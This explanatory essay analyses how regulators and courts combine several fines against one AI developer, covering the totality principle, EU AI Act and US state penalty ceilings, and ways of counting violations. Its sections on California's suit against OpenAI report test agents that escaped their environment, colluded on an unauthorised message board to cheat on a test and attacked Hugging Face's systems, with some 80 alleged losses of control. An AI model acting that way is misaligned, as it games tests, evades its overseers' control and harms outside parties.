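# Combining fines when one AI developer breaks several rules: the totality principle and its alternatives

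## What the totality principle is and what AI laws can fine

The totality principle is a rule for sentencing offenders who have committed more than one offence. It requires the combined penalty to be just and proportionate to the offending as a whole, so a judge may not simply add up the sentences for each offence. Courts developed the rule mainly for people facing several prison terms. Separate penalties could now also add up to a disproportionate total for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because recent AI laws impose many separate duties and one mishap can breach several of them.

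In an invented case, a developer releases a large language model without carrying out the risk assessment the law requires. It also keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a badly protected server. Criminals steal the weights and use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, harming patients. The developer reports the theft three weeks late. When the regulator asks about the risk assessment, the developer falsely replies that its staff completed one before release.

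This is one incident, meaning a connected set of events, but it involves four violations, each a breach of one legal duty: to assess risk, to secure the model, to report the incident and to answer the regulator truthfully. Suppose each violation on its own would deserve a fine of €10 million. The regulator could impose the full €40 million, or it could decide that this is too much for one connected failure and settle on €25 million or €15 million. It would have to justify whichever figure it chose.

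### Where the principle comes from

English judges applied the totality principle long before an official guideline set it out. The legal scholar D. A. Thomas described their practice in *Principles of Sentencing* (2nd edition, 1979), in a passage that the High Court of Australia quoted in *Mill v. The Queen* (1988). In Thomas's account, the judge first calculates each sentence properly and decides which should run one after another, and only then reviews the total and asks whether it is "just and appropriate". One court that Thomas quoted described this review as taking a "last look at the total just to see whether it looks wrong".

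The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for the criminal courts in England and Wales, has a statutory duty to give guidance on totality. Its guideline came into force on 11 June 2012. A revised version followed on 1 July 2023, as the Council's *Revised Totality guideline published* (2023) announced. The Council's *Revisions to the Totality guideline* (2023) gives the new wording, under which the overall sentence should reflect all of the offending, with reference to its overall harm and the offender's overall culpability, and should be just and proportionate. A total can therefore be too heavy, or too light if it ignores some of the offences.

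The Council did not define "just and proportionate". In response to the consultation on the revision, Professor Mandeep Dhami asked for a definition and for clear guidance on how far judges should adjust a sentence up or down. The Council thought a definition impracticable and declined to prescribe the size of adjustments. Dhami had also published a study of Crown Court data, which found that for most types of offence, penalties were no more severe in cases with several offences than in cases with one. The Council replied that the study compared single offences with only the lead offence in the larger cases, and did not show whether the other sentences ran at the same time or were added on. That is a fair objection, because any extra punishment would appear in the added sentences, but it does not establish how large the reductions are in practice. The totality principle gives a regulator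 a test for judging a total fine but no formula for calculating it.

### Concurrent and consecutive prison terms

Judges can manage the total sentence in a way that depends on the nature of imprisonment, by ordering prison terms to run consecutively (one after the other) or concurrently (at the same time). Before any early release, two four-year terms keep a person in prison for eight years if they are consecutive and four if they are concurrent. Terms can also partly overlap.

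The English guideline has no rigid rule for choosing between concurrent and consecutive terms. In its consultation text, the Council treated concurrent terms as ordinarily appropriate for offences that arise from the same incident or facts, such as one episode of dangerous driving that injures several people. It treated consecutive terms as ordinarily appropriate for unrelated offences, and for offences committed together where one has a distinct aggravating element, such as an assault on a constable to avoid arrest for something else. It also listed an attempt to pervert the course of justice in relation to another charged offence as an example for consecutive terms. The false answer to the regulator in the invented case closely resembles that last example.

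Under the revised guideline, judges ordinarily need to reduce consecutive terms somewhat, because simply adding them together rarely gives a proportionate sentence. They ordinarily need to increase concurrent terms somewhat, because the sentence for any single offence will often understate the seriousness of all the offences together.

In *Mill*, the defendant committed three armed robberies within six weeks, two in the Australian state of Victoria and one in Queensland. The Victorian court in effect gave him eight years for each of the first two, with six years of the second sentence overlapping the first, for a total of ten. He left prison on parole after eight years, and Queensland police arrested him for the third robbery. The Queensland judge sentenced him to another eight years. The High Court of Australia calculated that the combined sentence was, in practice, eighteen years. It thought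 a single court sentencing him for all three robberies would probably have made five or six years of the third sentence overlap as well, for a total of twelve or thirteen.

Under Queensland law, the second court could not backdate its sentence so that the terms would overlap. The High Court held that the only remaining option was to shorten the new sentence. It accepted that a shorter term would understate the seriousness of the robbery, but preferred that to the injustice of the longer total.

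Every court or regulator that sets several fines is in the same position as the Queensland judge. An offender can serve two prison sentences at the same time, but a company that owes two fines of €10 million has to pay €20 million, even if both fall due on the same day. In a consultation draft of the Sentencing Council's *Totality* guideline, the total of several fines is "inevitably cumulative". An authority that finds the total too high has to reduce some or all of the fines, or fine one violation and impose nothing for the rest. The English guideline has separate rules for doing so.

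### Criminal fines, administrative fines and civil penalties

The English guideline is for criminal courts, which impose criminal fines after a conviction. The main AI laws mostly use two other kinds of penalty, neither of which requires a conviction.

Administrative fines usually come from the public authority that investigated the case. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models such as large language models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It then sets the fine, which the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase. For other AI companies, national authorities enforce the Act under *Article 99*, and in some member states a court imposes the fine.

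A civil penalty is a sum payable to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. Typically a public official sues for it in a civil court. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's attorney general will bring these suits. The Act also allows a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to levy a smaller civil penalty itself, after notice and a hearing, rather than sue for one.

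The English guideline does not bind any of these authorities, so each must find another way to combine penalties. Their statutes provide limited guidance. Fines under Articles 99 and 101 must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and in California and New York the amount of the main penalties depends on the severity of the violation. These standards are fairly easy to apply to a single fine, but it is much less clear how they apply to four fines for one incident.

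### What the main AI laws can fine

Article 99 sets three tiers of fines, each with its own ceiling, the highest fine the law allows. The ceiling is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, did not change those amounts. It took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. It added two duties, both in Article 25, to the middle tier, and extended the rule for smaller firms to somewhat larger ones in the lower two tiers. It also prohibited two more practices, concerning intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. These prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus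 Regulation on AI* (2026).

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its turnover if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, withheld information or supplied misleading information, ignored a measure the Commission had requested, or refused access to a model for evaluation. A provider that misleads the Commission therefore risks the same maximum fine as for the safety failure it was trying to hide. Under Article 99, by contrast, a company that misleads a national authority risks at most 1% of its turnover.

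The Commission's power to impose these fines began on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, and that the EU's AI Office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues".

In the United States, the comparable laws are state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its penalty clause applies to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most computationally demanding models (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern and takes effect on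 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, Skadden, 2026). The amounts below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Clause | What it punishes | Ceiling | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99(3) | Prohibited AI practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | In force; two new prohibitions since 2 December 2026 |
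| EU AI Act, Article 99(4) | Breaches of duties by providers, importers, distributors, deployers and others | €15 million or 3% | Partly in force; main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems | €7.5 million or 1% | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaches by providers of general-purpose AI models, including misleading the Commission | €15 million or 3% | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
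| California, SB 53 | Missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents, failure to follow the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act, § 1427 | The same four kinds of breach | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | From 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, § 1428 | Failing to file a disclosure statement, or to correct false information in it | $1,000 per day | From 1 January 2027 |
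| Illinois, SB 315 | Violations of the state's AI safety act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027; some duties from 2028 |

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws set higher maximum fines. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million before it passed, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, until an amendment brought it closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

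A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. As of December 2026, nobody had formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

Suppose the developer in the invented case has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. Three per cent of that is €600 million, and Article 101 contains no express rule on how to add up several fines. In California, four violations could cost at most $4 million. In New York, the maximum is $10 million if the first counts as a first violation and the other three as later ones. How an authority combines the fines could therefore change the total by hundreds of millions of euros in Europe, but by a few million dollars in either state.

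All of these figures assume that the law recognises four violations, and it may not. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights qualifies in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. The invented developer has to report because patients were harmed.

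### Two possible defaults

Once an authority has listed the violations, it can start by either stacking or discounting the penalties. Stacking means setting a full penalty for each violation and adding them up, which gives €40 million in the invented case. Discounting means charging less than the sum because the violations belong to one incident. The discount might be slight, or it might reduce the total to a single fine of €10 million, with nothing added for the other three violations.

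Either stacking or discounting can be the default. If stacking is the default, the developer has to argue for a lower total, and if discounting is, the regulator has to explain why this developer should pay the full sum. The totality principle is compatible with either default. In Thomas's account, the judge adds up properly calculated consecutive sentences and reduces the total only if it looks wrong at the end. A judge who follows the revised English guideline expects from the outset that consecutive sentences will need some reduction.

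## Counting the violations

Stacking and discounting both start from a count of violations. That count depends on the unit of violation, meaning what the law counts as one violation. In the invented case, the regulator found four because it counted the provisions the developer breached. If it had counted days, the three-week delay in reporting the theft would alone have produced 21 violations.

The unit used to count violations can affect the total fine more than any later discount. A judge who finds a total too high might cut it by half or three quarters, while using a different unit can change it by a factor of a thousand.

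### Possible units

A regulator that counts provisions treats each broken duty as one violation, however long the breach lasted and however many people it affected. This is easy to apply, but a developer that reports an incident a year late commits as many violations as one that reports it a day late. Counting each day of a breach as a separate violation distinguishes the two. New York's lawmakers chose to count days for one duty in the RAISE Act, filing a disclosure statement.

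A regulator can also count acts, such as each misleading statement or unsafe test. Or it can count the people affected, as an Australian court did after a data breach at the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs.

With AI, a regulator could also count violations by model or by agent. Many duties concern a particular model, so a developer that releases three versions of a model without a risk assessment might commit one violation or three. One model can run as many agents, which are copies of it that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. If 500 agents running on one model break into a computer system, a regulator could count one violation or 500.

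Units can also be multiplied together. A developer that breaches two provisions, affecting the same 1,000 people on each of ten days, could face two violations if they are counted by provision alone, or 20,000 if they are counted by provision, person and day.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The case has just begun, and Bonta has not yet proved his allegations.

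According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that, by its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, and he says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing".

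The suit relies on two general laws much older than today's AI. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and requires courts to impose a civil penalty for each violation. The law of public nuisance covers dangers to the community at large. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

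Only the civil penalties depend on the number of violations. A judge who finds a public nuisance can order OpenAI to remove the danger without counting the violations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI described the models' actions as an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity test.

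### What the July attack could cost

Section 17206 of California's Business and Professions Code caps civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) at $2,500 per violation. The attack's investigators counted several different things, and each gives a different total.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found about the week from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, where they helped each other cheat on the test, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

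Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's log. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, on the forum Tildes, skybrian quoted a fuller reconstruction by the company, with about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 9 to 13 July, a span of five calendar days. OpenAI's report names two models.

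| Unit | Count | Maximum at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| The attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |
| Model | 2 | $5,000 |
| Calendar day | 5 | $12,500 |
| Loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| AI agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Cluster of attack actions | 6,280 | $15.7 million |
| Attack action | 17,000 | $42.5 million |

The row for losses of control covers all the incidents that Bonta says OpenAI admitted, while the other rows cover only the attack on Hugging Face. If a judge counted attack actions and then halved the total, OpenAI could still owe up to $21.25 million, about a hundred times the maximum for 80 losses of control.

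Several of these counts can change depending on how the incident is described. Bonta refers to hundreds of agents, but Hugging Face's timeline attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent" driven by a combination of OpenAI models. Both descriptions are reasonable, because one agent running for a week can do the same work as hundreds that each run for an hour and pass on their notes. A fine per agent would therefore depend partly on an engineering choice that has little to do with how dangerous the test was.

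The number of actions depends on what Hugging Face could recover and how its analysts divided them. Grouping related actions into clusters cuts the maximum by almost two thirds.

The number of models is clearer, but it doesn't reflect how much each contributed. Greenblatt estimated that one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. A fine per model would be the same for Sol as for the internal research model that did nearly all the rest.

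The figure of 80 has a different weakness. It comes from the defendant. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and that the true extent of its violations is therefore unknown. If he is right, 80 is a minimum, and withholding information has kept it low.

Even the largest figure in the table is small for OpenAI, which Florida's attorney general values at over $850 billion. At a maximum of $2,500 per violation, a state would have to count a very large number of violations to reach a penalty that matters to such a company. State lawyers therefore have a strong reason to argue for counting violations by the smallest unit a court will accept.

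### How California courts choose the unit

The UCL does not define what counts as a single violation, so judges decide case by case. Many of their decisions concern misleading advertising, where a judge might count each advertisement, each copy or each reader as a violation.

In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), a real estate agent placed a misleading advertisement in Southern California newspapers on eight occasions. The trial court held that a single edition of a newspaper could produce only one violation of each of two statutes. The state wanted to count a violation for each person the advertisement reached, potentially a newspaper's whole circulation. The Court of Appeal rejected both positions. It calculated that the state's method could produce a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each statute from advertising in the *Los Angeles Times* alone, which would violate the constitutional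 right to due process.

The court settled on at least one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read or responded to the advertisement. It thought this number would be reasonably related to what the advertiser gained or could have gained.

Later courts still tied the count to gain but made violations easier for the state to prove. In *People v. Morse* (1993), an attorney had mailed misleading offers to homeowners. The Court of Appeal allowed the state to count one violation per letter, without proof that anyone had read it, because the attorney had aimed the letters at homeowners and designed them to be noticed. In *People v. JTH Tax* (2013), it approved a count based on a percentage of the audience for a tax company's television and newspaper advertisements.

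The largest case is *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022). Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon sold pelvic mesh implants, and the trial judge found that its instructions and marketing had concealed serious risks from doctors and patients. Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* gives the judge's count as 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. At $1,250 per violation, the penalties came to nearly $344 million. The judge counted by both communication and statutory provision, so one misleading brochure could count under both laws.

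Ethicon argued that the judge should have counted days, or used a number based on how often women with the implants needed another operation. The judge found that the misconduct lasted 17 years. Counting every day under both laws gives about 12,400 violations, or $15.5 million at $1,250 each. Counting communications instead, as the judge did, produced a total 22 times as large. The judge's choice of penalty per violation had a smaller effect. At $1,250, it was half the legal maximum, which the attorney general had requested, so it halved the total.

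The Court of Appeal upheld the method. It reasoned that each item was an opportunity for gain because Ethicon had aimed its material at well-defined groups, mainly doctors who might implant the mesh and patients who might receive it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had argued in a brief to the court that the judge should have counted the consumers Ethicon advertised to. It said that several communications about a product like surgical mesh often make up a single advertisement. This argument has some merit, because if a doctor reads a brochure, a set of instructions and a conference presentation about the same implant, the company has arguably deceived that doctor only once. But counting consumers requires finding out how many people received the material, and Ethicon itself could not determine how many brochures its staff had distributed.

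The Court of Appeal was stricter about proof that each communication was misleading. The trial judge had also counted sales visits, meals with doctors and health fairs, reasoning that Ethicon trained its sales staff to deliver a uniform message. The Court of Appeal removed all 33,565 of these violations because there was no evidence of what anyone had said on these occasions. This reduced the penalty by about $42 million, to $302 million.

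Under the UCL, a judge also risks punishing a high number of violations twice. Section 17206 lists the number of violations among the circumstances a judge may consider when setting the amount for each one, and the judge then multiplies that amount by the same number. In *Johnson & Johnson*, the trial judge cited the "hundreds of thousands" of deceptive communications as one reason for choosing $1,250 per violation.

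Under these decisions, a court is unlikely to find 17,000 violations in the July attack. The agents' individual actions inside Hugging Face's systems gave OpenAI no obvious opportunity for gain, and to count them separately, a judge would first have to treat each one as a business practice of OpenAI. The unsafe tests are a more natural unit to count, since OpenAI runs tests to develop models it can sell.

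Bonta's allegation that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards most closely matches the earlier cases. A judge who followed *Johnson & Johnson* could count each copy of a misleading statement that OpenAI aimed at a defined group. For statements to the general public, under *Olson*, the judge could count the people who read or responded to them. Because OpenAI has so many users, either number could easily exceed 17,000, but Bonta would have to prove what each statement said and that it was likely to deceive.

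### The unit under SB 53

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the maximum under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). SB 53's penalty clause does not define when a repeated breach becomes several violations.

The duty itself sometimes suggests how to count violations. A developer must report each qualifying incident, so two unreported incidents would naturally count as two violations. Violations of the duty to follow the developer's own safety framework are harder to count, because a framework covers everything the developer does with its most advanced models. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test dangerous models only in isolated environments, and then breaks that promise in 80 tests. This could count as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or as 80 violations, with a maximum of $80 million. In New York, where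 later violations carry fines of up to $3 million each, the maximum would be $238 million if every test after the first counted as a later violation.

Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. He brought that allegation under the UCL, so the case may not settle how to count violations under SB 53.

How violations are counted sets the practical limit on a fine under SB 53, even though the amount of each penalty depends on the severity of the violation. A judge could reach a total of $800,000 by finding one serious violation, or by finding 80 lesser ones and imposing $10,000 for each. But if the judge finds only one violation, the fine can't exceed $1 million, however severe the conduct. Finding 80 would allow a much larger fine.

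### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of presenting ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing its dangers, and of collecting children's personal data without parental consent. The state's consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

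OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes, according to Action News Jax. It also said it had cooperated with police over two shootings that the complaint describes. In a later statement on several states' suits over ChatGPT, it said it had built in protections for children.

The Florida law applies to anyone who wilfully uses an unlawful "method, act, or practice", which gives a judge wide discretion over what counts as one violation. The attorney general says that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. The maximum fine is $10,000 if collecting children's data counts as one violation, but $200 million if each of, say, 20,000 children counts separately.

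The attorney general also describes three separate failures: to notify parents, to publish adequate information on the website, and to obtain verifiable consent. Counting all three for each child would raise the maximum to $600 million.

Counting one violation per person makes more sense for some of these duties than for others. A company has to get consent from each child's parents separately, but it can publish the required information for everyone on a single web page, so a missing page looks more like one violation.

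Violations are even harder to count in misleading advertising. If each of two million users counted as a violation, the maximum fine would be $20 billion. OpenAI could object to that total much as the court in *Olson* objected to counting a newspaper's whole circulation.

### Every scan as a violation

The Illinois Supreme Court accepted a very small unit for counting violations in *Cothron v. White Castle System* (2023). Latrina Cothron, who managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain, alleged that White Castle required employees to scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use its computers, and that an outside firm verified each scan.

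Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act prohibited companies from collecting or disclosing biometric data without consent. As the Act stood in 2023, people could claim $1,000 or $5,000 for "each violation" (Sidley, *Illinois Supreme Court Clarifies Accrual for Illinois Biometric Privacy Act Claims*). These sums were damages for the people affected rather than civil penalties, but the problem of how to count violations is the same.

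The court ruled by four votes to three that a claim arose with every scan and every transmission to another company, not only with the first of each. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the majority considered this the plain meaning of the Act.

An employee who scans a finger twice a day for 250 working days produces 500 scans a year. If the company also sends each scan to an outside firm, there are 1,000 violations, worth $1 million at the lower rate. Counting only the first scan and the first transmission would give $2,000. The title of lawyers Kaltenbach and Zielinski's article on the decision, *The $17 Billion Slider*, gives an idea of the sum at stake across a whole workforce.

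White Castle and several outside groups had warned the court about the size of such awards, but the majority thought the Act's wording settled how to count violations. The court left trial judges to decide how much to award, up to $5,000 per violation, according to Inside Class Actions' *New BIPA claims accrue with every scan or transmission of biometric information* (2023). A judge could therefore find 1,000 violations and still award far less than $1 million.

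This protects a company only if the case reaches that stage. A company deciding whether to settle does not know how lenient the judge will be, so it has to take the full count seriously. Insurance Journal noted that the ruling could raise settlements for this kind of repeated violation.

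## Deciding which violations belong to one incident

A count of violations does not show how closely they are connected. The repeated fingerprint scans at White Castle all came from one practice. The invented developer left its server badly protected before the theft and lied to the regulator afterwards, probably for different reasons. An authority that wants to reduce the total fine when violations are connected needs a test for which ones belong together.

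The most detailed published test comes from European privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal basis for using personal data, keep the data secure, inform the people concerned and report data breaches, so an organisation can break several rules in one incident. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) explain how national authorities should handle such cases. Fines under the EU AI Act raise a very similar problem, although the guidelines do not cover them.

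### The Board's sequence of questions

An authority that follows the guidelines first decides whether the company's actions were one course of conduct or several. If they were one, the authority checks whether that conduct broke one rule or several. If it broke several, the authority decides whether one of those rules displaces the others or they all apply. The answers place the case in one of three categories.

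| Conduct | Rules | Category | Result under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One displaces the others | Concurrence of offences | A fine based only on the rule that prevails |
| One | Several apply together | Unity of action | One total, within the ceiling for the gravest violation |
| Several | Each conduct breaks its own | Plurality of actions | Separate fines with no shared ceiling |

The GDPR describes one conduct as "the same or linked processing operations", and processing covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data. The Board considers operations linked if they come from a unitary will and are so closely related in context, space and time that an objective observer would see one coherent conduct. Context includes whose data the company used and for what purpose. The Board warns authorities not to assume a link easily, because that would weaken deterrence.

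In the Board's example 1b, a data broker decides to collect people's shopping histories from dozens of retailers without a legal basis, to predict how they will vote or whether they will quit their jobs. As part of the same decision, the broker chooses to leave the project out of its records, not to inform the people concerned, and to ignore their requests for access to their data. The Board treats all of this as one conduct.

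In Example 1c, a building authority runs an intrusive background check on a job applicant. Five days later, it demands excessive information from its suppliers. A week after that, a hacker steals data about citizens who had filed requests with the authority, and the authority fails to report the breach. The Board considers these three separate conducts. It reaches the same conclusion in Example 3, where an inspection finds that an organisation had no procedure for reviewing its website's security, had not told employees how it used their data, and had not reported a breach of supplier data.

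In both examples, the breach involved different data from the other violations, and in Example 1c the authority's security was adequate. Neither example covers a company whose poor security causes a breach that it then reports late, as happened in the invented AI case. The examples therefore don't show that failing to report a breach is always separate from the failings that came before it.

The Board's criteria could support either answer in that case. The late report and the poor security concern the same model and the same theft. The Board also lets authorities include any infringement that relates to linked operations and may affect them, which is broad enough to cover a late report. But a developer can decide to delay a report only after it learns of the theft, often months after it chose its security measures. Treating the delay as separate seems the better reading, unless the developer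 planned from the start to hide any theft.

The Board describes plurality of actions as violations that came to an authority's attention together only by coincidence, but the category also covers everything that the other two leave out. A theft and the late report of it are hardly linked by coincidence, yet they can still fall into this category if neither of the other two fits. A single incident can therefore contain several conducts in the Board's sense.

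### When one rule displaces another

If there was only one conduct, the authority still has to check whether all the rules apply. The Board lists three principles under which one rule displaces another.

Under specialty, a specific rule displaces a general one that has the same objective. Suppose an AI law required developers to protect their models with reasonable care and also to encrypt the weights. If a developer's only failing was to leave the weights unencrypted, the authority would fine it under the encryption rule alone. If the developer had also given hundreds of contractors access to the server, both rules would apply, because the encryption rule does not cover access to the server.

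Under subsidiarity, one rule gives way to another, either because the law provides for this or because the first rule describes a lesser wrong with the same objective. For example, an administrative offence can give way to a criminal one.

Consumption applies when breaking one rule regularly leads to breaking another, often because the first breach is a preliminary step to the second. A developer could argue that this covers a missing risk assessment, since a company that never assesses a model's risks will usually fail to guard against them. The regulator could reply by citing another passage in the guidelines, where the Board concludes that two rules have separate objectives and justify separate fines if breaking the first automatically breaks the second, but not the other way round.

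These two passages are hard to reconcile, and the guidelines give no example of consumption, although the privacy group noyb asked for examples of both subsidiarity and consumption in its comments on the 2022 draft. On a missing risk assessment, the regulator probably has the better argument. The duty to assess risk is meant to make someone check before release, so it applies even to a developer whose safeguards turn out to be adequate.

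Unity of action can also cover repeated breaches of a single rule. The Board gives the example of a company that sends several waves of unlawful marketing emails in one day. The GDPR's wording covers only breaches of several provisions, but the Board applies it here too, because a company that breaks one rule many times should not fare worse than one that breaks many rules at once. On this reasoning, a developer that ran 80 unsafe tests in one afternoon could argue that they were a single action. Its case would be much weaker if different teams had run the tests over several months.

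### Course of conduct in Australia

Australian courts ask whether separate penalties would punish the same wrong twice. The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Construction, Forestry, Mining and Energy Union v Cahill* (2010) shows that judges can disagree about this even when the facts are simple.

A union organiser, Bob Mates, wanted a construction company to re-employ three people at a building site near Melbourne. On 15 February 2006 he told the company's director that the project was "not going to happen" unless it did. Two days later he repeated the threat at the union's offices, with other people present. On 21 February he went to the site and shut down a crane. The trial judge treated these as three separate violations, despite their common purpose, and ordered the union to pay A$18,500 for each threat and A$38,500 for the shutdown, a total of A$75,500.

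The union appealed, arguing that there had been a single course of conduct. Two of the three appeal judges rejected this. They held that a shared motive is seldom enough to show that separate acts are the same wrong, and that the course-of-conduct principle is a "tool of analysis" that courts need not use.

Justice Moore agreed that shutting down the crane was a different kind of wrong from threatening to do so. But he thought Mates had "simply performed the same unlawful act twice" when he repeated the threat. He pointed out that related violations nearly always happen at different times, and that there was no evidence that the change of place or audience had made the second threat worse. He would have imposed A$15,000 for both threats together, reducing the union's total to A$53,500.

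Moore's approach is more useful to a regulator than the trial judge's list of differences, because it focuses on whether each difference made the conduct worse. Differences in time and place are easy to list but may have little to do with how much punishment a company deserves.

The court was much less willing to group violations in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Yazaki Corporation* (2018). Yazaki and a competitor, Sumitomo Electric, had secretly agreed which of them would win contracts to supply wiring for the 2011 Toyota Camry. The court identified five acts:

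1. making the agreement
2. working out the prices each company would quote
3. submitting Yazaki's prices to Toyota in Japan
4. directing Yazaki's Australian subsidiary to submit prices there
5. the subsidiary's submission of those prices to Toyota in Australia

The first judge had sorted these acts into two courses of conduct and imposed A$9.5 million. Yazaki argued that they all served a "single underlying wrong", the rigging of one customer's choice of supplier for one car. The appeal judges said this described the violations too generally. Parliament had deliberately made reaching a cartel agreement and carrying it out separate violations, and a court should not undo that distinction by grouping violations too freely. They treated only the last two acts as one course of conduct and set penalties of A$14 million, A$12 million, A$12 million, A$4 million and A$4 million, totalling A$46 million.

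The new grouping accounts for only part of the increase, because the appeal judges also calculated a higher maximum for each violation. They also held that violations in one course of conduct do not share a single maximum, so grouping has a weaker effect in Australia than under the GDPR.

A judge who followed *Yazaki* would hesitate to merge an AI developer's violations of the duties to publish accurate information and to report incidents, because lawmakers wrote those duties separately. That would be true even if the developer said that everything it did wrong came from one rushed release, much as Yazaki said that everything came from one rigged contract. The developer would still have some room to argue. In an earlier case that *Cahill* discusses, also about Mates, appeal judges held that two violations could form one course of conduct even though the statute listed them separately.

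The data breach at Australian Clinical Labs comes closest to the AI example. Hackers stole 86 gigabytes of data from a business the company had recently bought, and published the data on the dark web. In *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (2025), the judge counted a violation for each of about 223,000 people, but treated these violations as one course of conduct because they all came from the same inadequate security. The penalty for all of them was A$4.2 million.

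The company paid another A$800,000 for failing to assess promptly whether a reportable breach had occurred, and A$800,000 for notifying the regulator late. It took 24 days to notify the regulator after learning that the data was online, when it could have done so within two or three. The decision is a precedent, though not a strong one, for penalising a report about three weeks late separately from the security failure behind it. The company and the regulator had agreed on the penalties, and nobody asked the judge to group all three failures together.

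### The American grouping rule

Federal sentencing guidelines in the United States give each offence a numerical level, which helps determine the sentence. Section 3D1.2 required judges to group convictions that involved "substantially the same harm". The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026) reprints the full section and deletes it with effect from 1 November 2026.

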